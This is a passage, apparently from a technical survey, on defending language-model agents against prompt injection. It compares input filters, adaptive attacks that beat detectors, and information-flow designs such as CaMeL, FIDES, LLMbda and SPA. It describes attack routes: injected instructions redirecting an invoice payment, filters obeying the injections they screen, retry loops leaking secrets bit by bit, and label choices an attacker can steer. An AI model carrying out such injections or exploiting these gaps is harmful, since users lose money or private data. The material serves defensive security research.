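Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *No More, No Less*. They took 89 tasks for command-line agents and moved a necessary detail from each user's request into a file or program output that the agent would probably read. They then placed an irrelevant instruction next to it. In a task about a damaged database, the necessary text contains a description of what is wrong with the file and an instruction to repair it, while the irrelevant text is an instruction to save the version number of the operating system's kernel.

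All six defences tested, including PromptArmor and a firewall, reduced both the number of irrelevant instructions that agents followed and their task success. The most extreme case was SIC, which uses a model to sanitize tool output. With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, SIC cut the share of irrelevant instructions followed from 65% to 3%, but it also removed necessary text, and task success fell from 36% to 1%. Task Shield, which judges relevance to the user's request, did much better with that model, with 7% of irrelevant instructions followed and 33% task success, but not with the other two models tested.

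The same benchmark gives some idea of how often 2026 models ignore irrelevant instructions without a filter. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of them, GPT-5.5 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. General ability did not predict the result, since GPT-5.5 solved slightly more of the original tasks than Claude did. The instructions were harmless, so a model that obeyed them would not necessarily obey harmful ones. Models released since the spring may also do better.

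Resistance also varies with the task. In Geng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 without a filter followed at most 13% of injections in five of the six datasets, but 68% in the sixth, a code-completion dataset. A developer who tested only the first five might well decide not to use a filter.

### What happens when attackers adapt

All the rates in the table come from attacks that were not designed to beat the defence being tested. A real attacker can study the filter and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to them, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

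Stronger attacks raised the attack success rate from as little as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95% for two defences that mark text or repeat the user's request. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the defences were detectors, which classify a text as safe or unsafe. Automated search beat three of them in over 90% of attempts and PIGuard in 71%. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared automated search with human participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, as a group, succeeded 100% of the time.

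The study did not test this section's designs directly, because none of its 12 defenses deletes or rewrites part of a text and passes on the rest. But it did test detectors, which are similar to PromptArmor's first step. PromptArmor first decides whether a text contains an injection, and leaves the text unchanged if it finds none. An attacker who can fool that decision therefore avoids the deletion step.

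The filters' developers ran their own adaptive tests, with much better results. Attack success was 0.34% for PromptArmor, at most 4% for PISanitizer and at most 2.4% for SONAR. Shkolnikov reports the largest drop, from 94% of attacks resisted to 87%. The PromptArmor test shows why such figures need care. Shi and colleagues used an automated search to find attacks that worked despite the filter. The best of these succeeded against an unprotected agent only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for attacks found by the same search without the filter. The search seems to have found only weak attacks, so its failure to beat PromptArmor is poor evidence that no strong attack exists. Nasr and colleagues argue that experiments cannot prove a defence robust, because researchers can only try hard to break it and fail.

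### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

The difference between a rate and an information flow guarantee is easy to write down. Let *D* be the distribution of texts in a test, and let *A*(*F*(*x*)) be what the agent does after filter *F* has cleaned text *x*. The published figures estimate

*r*(*D*) = Pr[*A*(*F*(*x*)) achieves the attacker's goal], with *x* drawn from *D*.

A guarantee would cover every *x*, including texts that nobody has written yet. If the attacker's texts come from another distribution *D*′, then

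|*r*(*D*′) − *r*(*D*)| ≤ TV(*D*, *D*′),

where TV is the total variation distance that Fei and colleagues used in their limit on judging by text alone. An attacker who writes texts unlike those in the test pushes this distance towards 1, and the bound is then useless.

Real attackers may have less freedom than Nasr and colleagues' search, which received the detector's score after every attempt. A thief sending emails to a company would not get that score, but could practise in private against many filters, because they use models that anyone can download or rent. The thief could also send more emails. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.47%, PromptArmor's rate with GPT-4o, the chance of at least one success in 150 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0047)¹⁵⁰, or about 51%.

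A second reason to doubt the filter is that it has to read the injected instructions and may follow them. Datta and colleagues observed this in a defence that paraphrases everything before the main model reads it. In 82.7% of cases, the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task itself. The main model's answers then looked safe because the instruction was already gone. A quarantined filter has no tools, so it cannot send money. But it can follow an instruction to write that the supplier's new account is approved, and the planner then receives that sentence as clean text.

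A model that an attacker can steer in one role may resist in another. About 55% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-4.1 as an unprotected agent, yet as a filter it missed only 0.13% of contaminated texts. A filter can be manipulated even if it cannot follow instructions. A classifier cannot carry out an injected task, but its score still depends on words that the attacker chose, and most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues beat were classifiers of this kind. The output of SPILLWAY's patterns also depends on the attacker's words, but anyone can read the rules and work out exactly what they let through.

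The third difficulty is that nobody can prove that a text "contains no instruction", because the phrase has no formal definition. Su and Wassermann could define a safe database input because SQL has a grammar. An invoice is itself a request to pay, so a filter that removed every request would leave little of it. In Mavali and colleagues' tasks, the necessary text is also an instruction, and the user's goal distinguishes it from the irrelevant one. A designer can choose a narrower property that a program can check, such as "matches none of these patterns", but the proof then doesn't rule out attacks that avoid those patterns. CommandSans learns what counts as an instruction from examples that language models helped to label, which gives a working definition that nobody could use in a theorem.

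### A limit on filters in general

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient prompt filter exists. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, encodings that take a set amount of computing time to open even if many machines work in parallel. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not. Hostile and innocent prompts are therefore computationally indistinguishable to the filter, so it cannot block hostile prompts without blocking almost as many innocent ones.

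Here, unlike in Fei and colleagues' bound, the two kinds of text may differ greatly, as long as no program running within the filter's time limit can tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a cryptographic hardness assumption, and that the filter has less computing time than the model it protects. The second assumption usually holds in practice. PISanitizer uses a model with 8 billion parameters to protect GPT-5, and SONAR's classifier is smaller still. The protected model must also solve the puzzle and act on its contents. The proof constructs models that do this but does not show that any commercial model would. The theorem concerns requests for harmful content rather than injections in an agent's data, although a filter on incoming text has the same task in both cases. It therefore rules out a general proof that external filters with less computing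 time than the protected model work for every model, but it does not predict how often any particular filter fails.

### The case for filtering anyway

Defenders reply that security rarely depends on a single perfect barrier. If one filter misses 5% of attacks and another misses 10%, together they would miss 0.5%, provided their mistakes are independent. Combining filters may reduce misses by about this much against attackers who do not adapt, such as those behind the blunt injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that stacking them did not stop their adaptive attacks, since an attacker can search for one text that passes every detector.

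Layered defenses help more when they fail for different reasons. Shkolnikov found that passivation and source tags miss different attacks, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Ordinary code outside the model, rather than either defense, chooses the operation and authorizes any action, using only trusted inputs. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text cannot change those decisions, so an injection that gets past the filter can still corrupt an answer but cannot authorize a payment.

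## Guarantees that hold because the model's output stays labelled untrusted

Developers can apply the principle that protects payments in Shkolnikov's design to a whole agent. A language model still reads the thief's email, but its output stays labelled untrusted, so security does not depend on whether the model obeys the thief.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic arrangement in 2023 and called it the dual-LLM pattern. Garby and colleagues describe it as pairing a quarantined model with a planner that never reads untrusted data directly.

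The planner uses variable names to refer to text it cannot read. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls the email tool, and the program running the agent stores the emails in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner then asks the quarantined model to summarize that variable, and the program stores the summary in another variable. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the name of the summary variable, and the program inserts the text just before the call. An instruction injected into an email can ruin the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it cannot change the recipient, because the planner chose the recipient without reading any email.

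### A program written before the data arrives

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues extended the pattern in CaMeL (2025), whose planner writes the whole program before the interpreter fetches any data. For the emailed invoice, the program would fetch the message, use the quarantined model to extract the amount and the account, and call the payment tool with both. The planner never receives these values, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

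The email can still supply the account number, so a fixed program could pay a thief instead of the supplier. CaMeL therefore tracks data as well. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains that CaMeL attaches capabilities to each value, which record where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these capabilities against a policy written for that tool. A payment policy might require the account number to come from the user. Such policies can express more than trusted and untrusted labels can, but the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct.

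A program written in advance can even let data determine which tools run. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched off on an AgentDojo task in which the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the tools. When Girrens and Wang tested their system without label checks, attacks succeeded four times, all on the same task.

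### The label on a model's output

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one tool at a time and labels everything along the way. For a call to any model, with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it applies Denning's rule:

label(*output*) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ label(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ),

where ⊔ is the join. The inputs include every message in the conversation and the descriptions of the tools. The rule is deliberately conservative, because nobody can trace exactly which parts of the input shaped a model's answer. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may read.

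Applied naively, this rule causes label creep, because the first untrusted email raises the label of the whole conversation and every later tool call inherits it. FIDES checks the label on each part of a tool's result. If a part would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and leaves the rest in view. For example, the planner might see that an email has arrived, with variable names in place of its subject and body.

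When the planner in FIDES opens a variable, the conversation takes on that variable's label, and the policy blocks consequential calls from then on. FIDES also labels the call and each argument separately, so a policy can require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the message body.

### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. They compared it with a basic planner that reads every tool result and with a planner that stores untrusted results in variables it can never read. The task columns show the share of users' tasks completed when there was no attack.

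| Planner | Label checks | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic | on | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Variables only | on | 0 | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% |
| FIDES | off | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES | on | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES needed checks as well as data hiding to stop injections. With the checks off, the planner could open an untrusted variable and continue, and 21 injections succeeded. The checks stopped all of them, and reduced the number of completed tasks by less than they did for the basic planner.

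AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, and Costa and colleagues reported zeros only after inspecting the runs by hand and removing those three. For all the planners, they excluded blocked calls, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed the agent's text but not its actions. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often developers would label fields correctly.

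The policies in this test also did not require a tool's arguments to be trusted. An agent told to pay the emailed invoice could choose the payment tool in a trusted conversation and pass the tool a variable containing the thief's account number. The stricter rule from the original invoice example would block that payment.

Part of the lost utility came from GPT-4o's confusion about variables. With the checks on, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks using o1, a later reasoning model, compared with 41% using GPT-4o. Today's models would probably do better, but a better planner cannot help with a task that the policy forbids.

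### A theorem for every program and every model

Garby and colleagues give the strongest proof that this kind of labelling works. Their LLMbda calculus is a very small programming language for agents, designed to make it feasible to prove theorems about it. A program can send a message to a model, receive a reply, run the reply as code, and copy or clear the conversation. It can also test labels before acting. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. The program-counter label records what influenced the decision to run the current step.

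When a program sends a message, the conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the message's label. The model's reply runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label. If the conversation contains the thief's email, everything the reply computes is untrusted, including the results of any code the model wrote.

The theorem concerns an observer at some level *m* who can see values labelled at or below *m*. For integrity, the observer sees only trusted values. *C* ~ *C*′ means that two conversations look the same to this observer, and *e* ~ *e*′ means that two programs, with their data, look the same. For example, *e* and *e*′ might be the same agent holding either the supplier's email or the thief's.

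Let *D*(*C*, *e*) be the probabilities of the different results as the observer sees them. These may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability belongs to runs that never produce a result, either because they go on forever or because a label check stops them. Two such distributions *μ* and *ν* are compatible if some *ω* exists with

*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every result *q*, and Σ *ω*(*q*) ≤ 1.

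In other words, the two distributions could become equal if more of the runs finished. The property that Garby and colleagues prove is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference:

if *C* ~ *C*′ and *e* ~ *e*′, then *D*(*C*, *e*) and *D*(*C*′, *e*′) are compatible.

The guarantee holds for every observer level and every program in the calculus. If all runs finish, then compatible distributions are equal, so the guarantee becomes exact probabilistic noninterference.

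Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition that compared only the runs that finish, and found that it was wrong. For example, it rejects a program that tosses a public coin and reports the result, except that it runs forever if the coin lands heads and a secret bit is 1. The secret affects only whether this program finishes. When the secret is 0, the program reports heads and tails with probability 1/2 each. When the secret is 1, it still reports tails with probability 1/2 but never reports heads, so the share of tails among finished runs rises from half to all, and the simpler definition counts this as a leak. The two distributions are compatible, with *ω* giving 1/2 to each side of the coin.

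### The proof by skipping

The proof has to compare two runs that may do completely different things with data the observer cannot see. To avoid comparing them directly, Garby and colleagues define another way to run programs. It follows the normal rules until a label rises above what the observer may see, then skips that piece of computation and returns an empty placeholder.

Skipping can only raise the probability of a result that the observer sees. A hidden computation might run forever or fail a check, whereas a skipped one always finishes. Skipping also gives identical distributions for two starting points that look the same to the observer, because it never uses the values on which they differ. Write *μ* and *μ*′ for the two normal distributions and *ω* and *ω*′ for the two skipping ones. Then

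*μ* ≤ *ω* = *ω*′ ≥ *μ*′.

The probabilities in *ω* add up to at most 1, so *ω* is the common upper bound that compatibility requires, and the proof is complete.

The language model matters only to the claim that *ω* = *ω*′. If the observer can see the conversation, the model receives identical text in both runs, so its replies have the same probabilities. Otherwise, the skipping run ignores the reply. The model does not have to be honest, competent or able to resist injection in either case. The proof also does not depend on how the program parses replies, so a hostile reply cannot get around the guarantee by exploiting the parser.

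Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar earlier proved a similar property by deleting the hidden parts from a program's text before running it. That is impossible for an agent whose code does not exist until a model writes it, so the hidden parts have to be skipped during the run. There are 76 skipping rules in total. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to write both the proof and the interpreter that calls the model. Another theorem shows that the interpreter's results have the probabilities the calculus assigns, so the guarantee covers the program that actually runs.

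### How much an unfinished run can reveal

Compatibility also limits how far the visible results can differ. Write fail(*μ*) for the probability that a run produces no result. Then

½ Σ |*μ*(*q*) − *ν*(*q*)| ≤ (fail(*μ*) + fail(*ν*)) / 2.

Suppose an agent fails to finish in 2% of runs with the supplier's email and 4% with the thief's. The common upper bound *ω* exceeds *μ* by at most 0.02 in total and exceeds *ν* by at most 0.04. The gaps between *μ* and *ν* therefore add up to at most 0.06, so the distributions of trusted results differ by at most half that, or 3%, whatever the two emails contain. In the coin example, the failure rates are 0 and 50%, and the distributions differ by 25%, the most the formula allows.

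An observer who also notices failed runs can learn slightly more. The limit on what they can learn is the larger failure rate, which is 4% here, and it rises to 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, over ten independent runs. The guarantee is therefore strong for an agent that runs once and seldom fails, but much weaker for one that an attacker can repeatedly cause to fail.

### Weaker theorems

Costa and colleagues prove less about FIDES because they ask for less. Explicit secrecy fixes the sequence of steps that the agent took in one run and looks at the combined effect *g* of those steps on stored data. It requires that

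if *d* and *d*′ agree on all public data, then *g*(*d*) and *g*(*d*′) also agree on all public data.

The definition doesn't account for whether *d*′ would have led the agent to take different steps, so it misses implicit flows, such as the payment from which a supplier can infer that the balance was high enough. It also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, while the LLMbda theorem allows for random replies.

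Garby and colleagues say that FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one fixed kind of agent loop, but the second version of the FIDES paper contains no such theorem for integrity. FIDES protects against injected actions through its labelling rules and policy check, and the paper's formal definition concerns secrets.

Garby and colleagues say that f-secure, an earlier design by Fangzhou Wu and colleagues, has a proof of a form of noninterference for a fixed architecture. It guarantees that untrusted results do not reach the planner. But Girrens and Wang point out that f-secure does not check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call, so an attacker's account number could still reach a payment tool.

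*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, a privacy defence that marks text derived from secret records and intercepts every attempt to send it out. A separate language model then decides whether the text is safe to release. The paper's theorem states that no secret-derived text reaches an outsider unless that model wrongly approves it. Between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked in the paper's tests, which is a good result, but the theorem puts no limit on how often the model errs. The guarantee for LLMbda programs that never relabel data does not need an exception for model error.

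### What the guarantee takes for granted

The LLMbda theorem holds for every model, but only in deployments that meet four conditions. Labels must be correct where data enters, a check must guard every tool that matters, the tracking must cover everything that handles the data, and the observer must have no timing information. Microsoft's deployment of FIDES shows how hard the first two are to meet.

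In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that FIDES ships as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. Microsoft's documentation describes a Python version that hides untrusted results in variables by default and labels everything the quarantined model returns as untrusted. It checks labels before each tool call, and developers can have it ask a person for approval when a call breaks the policy.

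Developers have to label the data that their tools return, and the framework treats unlabelled data as untrusted and public. This default protects integrity, because a stranger's email stays untrusted even if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft describes the default as failing closed, but it fails open for confidentiality. A payroll tool without a label would return salaries marked as public, and the agent could then send them anywhere.

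A label can also be wrong when a developer has chosen it deliberately. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the server that connects agents to GitHub can label the files and issues it returns, and it marks those from private repositories as private and trusted. The trusted label would be wrong if a colleague had pasted an outsider's message into a private repository. The theorem would still hold, but it would not protect the agent from that message.

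Checks at sinks are incomplete as well. Microsoft also added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but they cover only some of GitHub's tools and no tools from other servers. Injected instructions can bypass every other check through an unchecked tool. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave another gap by treating the agent's final reply to the user as harmless, so the user may still read in a poisoned summary that the supplier has changed banks, and then pay the thief by hand.

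Software outside the labelled program gets no protection. The LLMbda theorem assumes that all sources of data are part of the program, but a real email server or bank is outside it. The theorem also assumes that a model's reply depends only on the current conversation. If a model provider carried memories from one conversation to another, an attacker's words could enter a conversation that is labelled trusted.

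The theorem also doesn't cover timing, since its observer sees results but can't measure how long they take. Costa and colleagues likewise exclude timing and the size of network messages. If an agent took noticeably longer to reply when the bank balance was low, a supplier could learn about the balance without breaking any of these guarantees.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One gap directly affects integrity because an untrusted value becomes trusted when it is inserted into a longer piece of text. They also built two programs that leak secrets.

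The skipped assignment described earlier leaks because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. The LLMbda interpreter instead stops a program that is about to change public data because of a secret. In one example, a program tells the model that *x* is false and then, only if a secret is true, tells it to set *x* to true. The interpreter blocks the second message because sending it would make the conversation's label depend on the secret.

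The refusal itself reveals the secret to anyone who can see whether the program halts, since the program always halts if the secret is true and always continues if it is false. The theorem permits this one-bit leak because it is termination-insensitive.

One bit may be tolerable if the program runs once, but the other leak works because CaMeL runs many times. Its interpreter sits inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed attempts, and CaMeL does not track labels through that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can release one bit. Suppose the balance is a whole number of euros below 2¹⁷ (131,072). A program that tested on each attempt whether the balance was in the upper half of the remaining range would find the exact figure in 17 attempts.

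CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the risk that they carry data from one attempt to the next, but an attempt's success or failure still reveals one bit. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the program, so labels follow the data from one attempt to the next. The agent that Garby and colleagues built in the calculus avoids the problem by testing its code on invented data before touching the real account. However, the theorem covers only one run of the whole program, so restarting an LLMbda agent whenever it halted would reintroduce the same leak outside the calculus.

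### Checking the whole plan in advance

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, avoids both kinds of leak by checking a complete plan before any tool runs. The planner writes the plan in a restricted language with six kinds of step: fetching stored data, calling a tool, asking the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. The language has no arithmetic and doesn't let the planner define its own functions, so a checker can determine which data each step depends on.

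The checker keeps a program-counter label as it goes through the plan. At a branch, it joins the condition's label to this label and examines both alternatives, because it cannot know which one will run. If the condition depends on an untrusted email, everything inside the branch counts as untrusted, even a payment of a fixed amount to a known account. Values computed inside a branch do not exist outside it, so no variable can reveal which branch ran. If the checker rejects a plan, the request ends and the planner gets no second attempt or error message, so there is no retry loop to exploit.

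SPA also handles requests that span several days. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent fetches an invoice on Monday and is told on Tuesday to pay it. SPA stores the invoice with its labels. On Tuesday it shows the planner only a description of the stored data, which the planner wrote on Monday before the invoice arrived. The thief's text therefore cannot influence the new plan, and the account number is still labelled untrusted when the plan retrieves it. Girrens and Wang give the checking algorithm but no noninterference theorem.

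SPA's evaluation used AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attack runs, with GPT-5.4 nano for both models. Fixing the plan in advance cut the attack success rate to 0.4%, and adding the label checks cut it to zero. But the checks also lowered task completion when there was no attack, from 53% to 29%. The checker rejected about 53% of all plans, mostly because they passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. In a version with requests spread over several turns, the checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Attacks there succeeded in 0.2% of runs, a figure that includes two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan.

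SPA's loss is larger than FIDES's, partly because SPA checks the integrity of every argument and rejects a call to a tool that requires trusted input if even one argument is untrusted. The models and baselines also differ, so comparing the two losses doesn't isolate the effect of stricter checking.

### Tasks that become impossible

All these systems treat the quarantined model's output as text the attacker could have written, and they prevent it from causing an action that requires trusted data. This also blocks those actions when the email is genuine and the model has processed it correctly.

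Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final reply solves it whatever the data contains. Summarizing three emails for a colleague comes close, because the calls are always the same and only the text inside the variables changes. An example of a data-dependent task is checking the inbox for a meeting request and creating a calendar entry only if there is one. The choice of which tools to call depends on what the emails say, so under strict labelling that choice is untrusted. By their count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo and 10% of the travel tasks, but about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

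More precise labels can make some of these tasks possible. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In a FIDES run, the planner saw the trusted dates and amounts while the untrusted description stayed in a variable. The planner judged one amount suspiciously high and changed the password without breaking the policy. This works only if the trusted fields contain enough information to decide whether a transaction is suspicious, and a careful person would also have read the description.

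Paying the emailed invoice fails for a different reason. The sequence of calls is always the same, but the amount and the account come from the email. A policy that checks arguments therefore blocks the payment, but without that check an attacker could choose the account. Garby and colleagues report a similar problem with TypeGuard, which enforces comparable policies using Haskell. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without the policies and 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

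Under strict labels, the assistant can still show the user a summary of the invoice or forward it to an accountant the user named. It can also pay the supplier an amount the user typed in, to an account in the firm's records. Before the assistant can make a payment using the amount and account given in the email, a person or a program must declare both trusted.

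## Estimating which inputs influenced a model's output

Label creep can block actions that have nothing to do with untrusted data. Suppose an assistant reads twenty emails, one of them from a stranger, and the user then asks it to book the usual meeting room. The stranger's email is still in the conversation, so the join rule marks the booking as untrusted even if the email didn't influence it. The rule has to do this because any token in a model's input can affect any token in its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem and suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input.

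Several research groups have tried to estimate which inputs influenced a model's output, so that the output keeps only the labels of those inputs. A perfect estimate could allow the room booking, but not the payment for the emailed invoice, because the amount and the account come from the email. Estimates can also be wrong, and an agent that drops the label of an input that did matter lets through the influence that labels are supposed to stop.

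### Answering again from fewer documents

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) uses an estimate to choose the inputs but not to produce the answer. The program first runs the model on the prompt *x* and all the documents *C* it has read, whose labels have the join *L*, and gets an answer *y* of *n* tokens. It then tries labels *L*′ less restrictive than *L*. For each one, it keeps only the documents *C*(*L*′) whose labels are at or below *L*′, and checks how likely the model would have been to give the same answer with only those documents.

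The measure is perplexity,

PP(*y* | *x*, *C*) = (∏ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *C*, earlier tokens of *y*))^(−1/*n*),

which is 1 if the model was certain of every token and 2 if every token was as uncertain as a coin toss. A label passes if

PP(*y* | *x*, *C*(*L*′)) − PP(*y* | *x*, *C*) ≤ *λ*,

where *λ* is a tolerance that the developer sets. Siddiqui and colleagues used 0.2 in their agent test. If the perplexity of the room booking is 1.10 with all twenty emails and 1.15 with the trusted ones alone, the untrusted label can go. Without the supplier's email, however, the model would have to guess the invoice amount, so perplexity would rise sharply and the label would stay.

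The program then discards *y*, runs the model again on *x* and *C*(*L*′), and returns the new answer with the label *L*′. The second run makes the method attractive because an attacker who fools the perplexity test still gets no text into the final answer, which the model writes without the attacker's document in its input.

The search takes one comparison if the only labels are trusted and untrusted, but the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of documents if every document has its own label. The search is guaranteed to find every minimal label only if adding documents never makes the answer less likely, a condition that often fails in practice.

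Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two Llama 2 models from 2023, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In the hardest search, each question came with 14 separately labelled documents, and the method found exactly the right sets for 86% of questions. On pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, 647 of 3,465 questions allowed a better label than the join rule gives. The method found the better label in 57% of those cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. About a fifth of the improved labels were too permissive, so the second answer lacked something used in the first.

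The agent test had 40 conversations, and a better label was possible in 20 of them. The method found it in 17 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used found it in 9 cases with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one. The new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the old ones did. Twenty cases are too few to tell us much about how an agent would perform in daily use.

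### The choice of documents is an implicit flow

Once *L*′ is fixed, the final answer depends only on documents at or below *L*′, as Siddiqui and colleagues say, even if the others contain injections. But the discarded documents influence which *L*′ the program picks, because the perplexity test uses an answer generated from all the documents.

How much this matters depends on the labels. With just two of them, let *π*(*u*) be the probability that the test passes when the untrusted email is *u*, and let *ω*(*q*) be the probability that the model gives answer *q* from the trusted documents alone. Someone who sees only trusted values sees answer *q* with probability

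*μ*(*q*) = *π*(*u*) *ω*(*q*).

The email changes how often a trusted answer appears but not the answer's content. If the agent stops whenever the test fails, then *μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) regardless of the email's content, which is the compatibility condition in the theorem by Garby and colleagues. An attacker can still stop the agent at will, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that distracting text can keep a label from improving. If the agent does something else when the test fails, such as booking a different room, the email determines which of two trusted actions the agent takes.

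With more labels, the attacker can choose between answers even if every run finishes. Suppose the firm holds two trusted documents about a supplier, each with its own label. An old contract names an account that a dismissed employee of the supplier still controls, and a later letter names the current account. The employee emails an invoice that mentions the old account, and the model's first answer repeats it. That answer is likely given the contract alone but not given the letter alone, so the program can keep the contract, discard the letter and the email, and return the old account number with a trusted label. If the email had been honest, the program would have kept the letter instead and returned the current account number.

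Both account numbers come from trusted documents, but the email's sender picked which one gets paid. The two runs finish with different trusted results, so they break noninterference even in its weaker, termination-insensitive form. They would still satisfy explicit secrecy, which ignores implicit flows. Costa and colleagues say their framework could accommodate permissive propagation, though they leave it out for simplicity.

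A choice among *k* labels can leak at most log₂ *k* bits. The test with 14 separately labelled documents has 2¹⁴ possible labels, so each question can leak up to 14 bits, which is more than enough to select one account from a long list.

A developer can also remove the leak by choosing the label first. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a program that knows in advance which label it needs can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. The untrusted documents then have no effect, provided the retriever ignores them too. A retriever that returns a fixed number of documents might let an untrusted one take the place of a trusted one. The drawback is that the answer will be poor whenever the model needed the untrusted documents, which is the problem the search was meant to avoid.

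### Measuring sensitivity

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), short for geometric information flow, measures influence from inside the model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. GIF calculates how much the next token would reveal about small random changes to the embeddings of a chosen passage.

Let *U* be Gaussian noise with variance *τ* in each coordinate of the passage's embeddings, and let *Y* be the next token. The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(*U*; *Y*), which measures how much someone learns about *U* by seeing *Y*. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, so GIF replaces the model with a simpler channel that treats it as linear near the actual prompt and adds Gaussian noise to its output. Three matrices describe this channel:

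- *J*, the Jacobian, gives the change in the model's final internal state for a small change in each embedding coordinate.
- *W* turns that state into a score for every possible next token.
- *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ describes how changes in the scores alter the token probabilities *p*.

Together they form *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ*, and the information that passes through the simpler channel is

GIF(*τ*) = ½ log det(Id + *τM*) = ½ Σ log(1 + *τm*ᵢ),

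where Id is the identity matrix and the *m*ᵢ are the eigenvalues of *M*. Each eigenvalue shows how strongly the output responds to changes in one direction.

Štorek and colleagues prove, with a proof checked in Lean, that this score is locally sound:

I(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF(*τ*) + o(*τ*) as *τ* → 0.

The term o(*τ*) is an error that shrinks faster than *τ*. The proof assumes that, close to the prompt, the error of the linear approximation grows no faster than the square of the change. The guarantee covers one prompt, one passage, one output position and vanishingly small changes. It does not give a noise level at which the error is known to be small.

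In practice, even the score is an estimate, because *M* is too large to compute. The program estimates its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, by sending random probes through the model and back. The formula that Štorek and colleagues adopt requires at least 181 probes for the estimate to be within 10% of the right value with 95% probability. Far fewer are enough to rank tokens by influence, and the detector uses only the ranking. It marks the most influential passages and asks a language model whether to allow the tool call, so the proved bound on information does not determine the final decision.

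GIF works well as a ranking. Štorek and colleagues ran six open models on two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents leak private data. They labeled the injected or private tokens for the scoring program and checked whether those tokens ranked higher in runs where the agent broke the policy. When they scored runs using the top 50 tokens, a run with a violation outscored one without 91% of the time on AgentDojo, 92% on MSB and 75% on AgentDAM, compared with 50% for guessing. On the two injection benchmarks, a small judge (Qwen 3 8B) with the top three passages marked matched GPT-5.5 reading the whole run, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

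### Attacks outside the local region

An attacker can move the embeddings a long way by writing different words, and the theorem does not cover changes that large. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that, under such changes, a local measure can be almost zero for an input that completely determines the output.

Their example has a model with two possible next tokens, which could be "pay" and "wait". A single number *u* represents the email. The score for "pay" is 20*u* and the score for "wait" is 0. At *u* = 1, the model pays with near certainty, and *M*, here a single number, is

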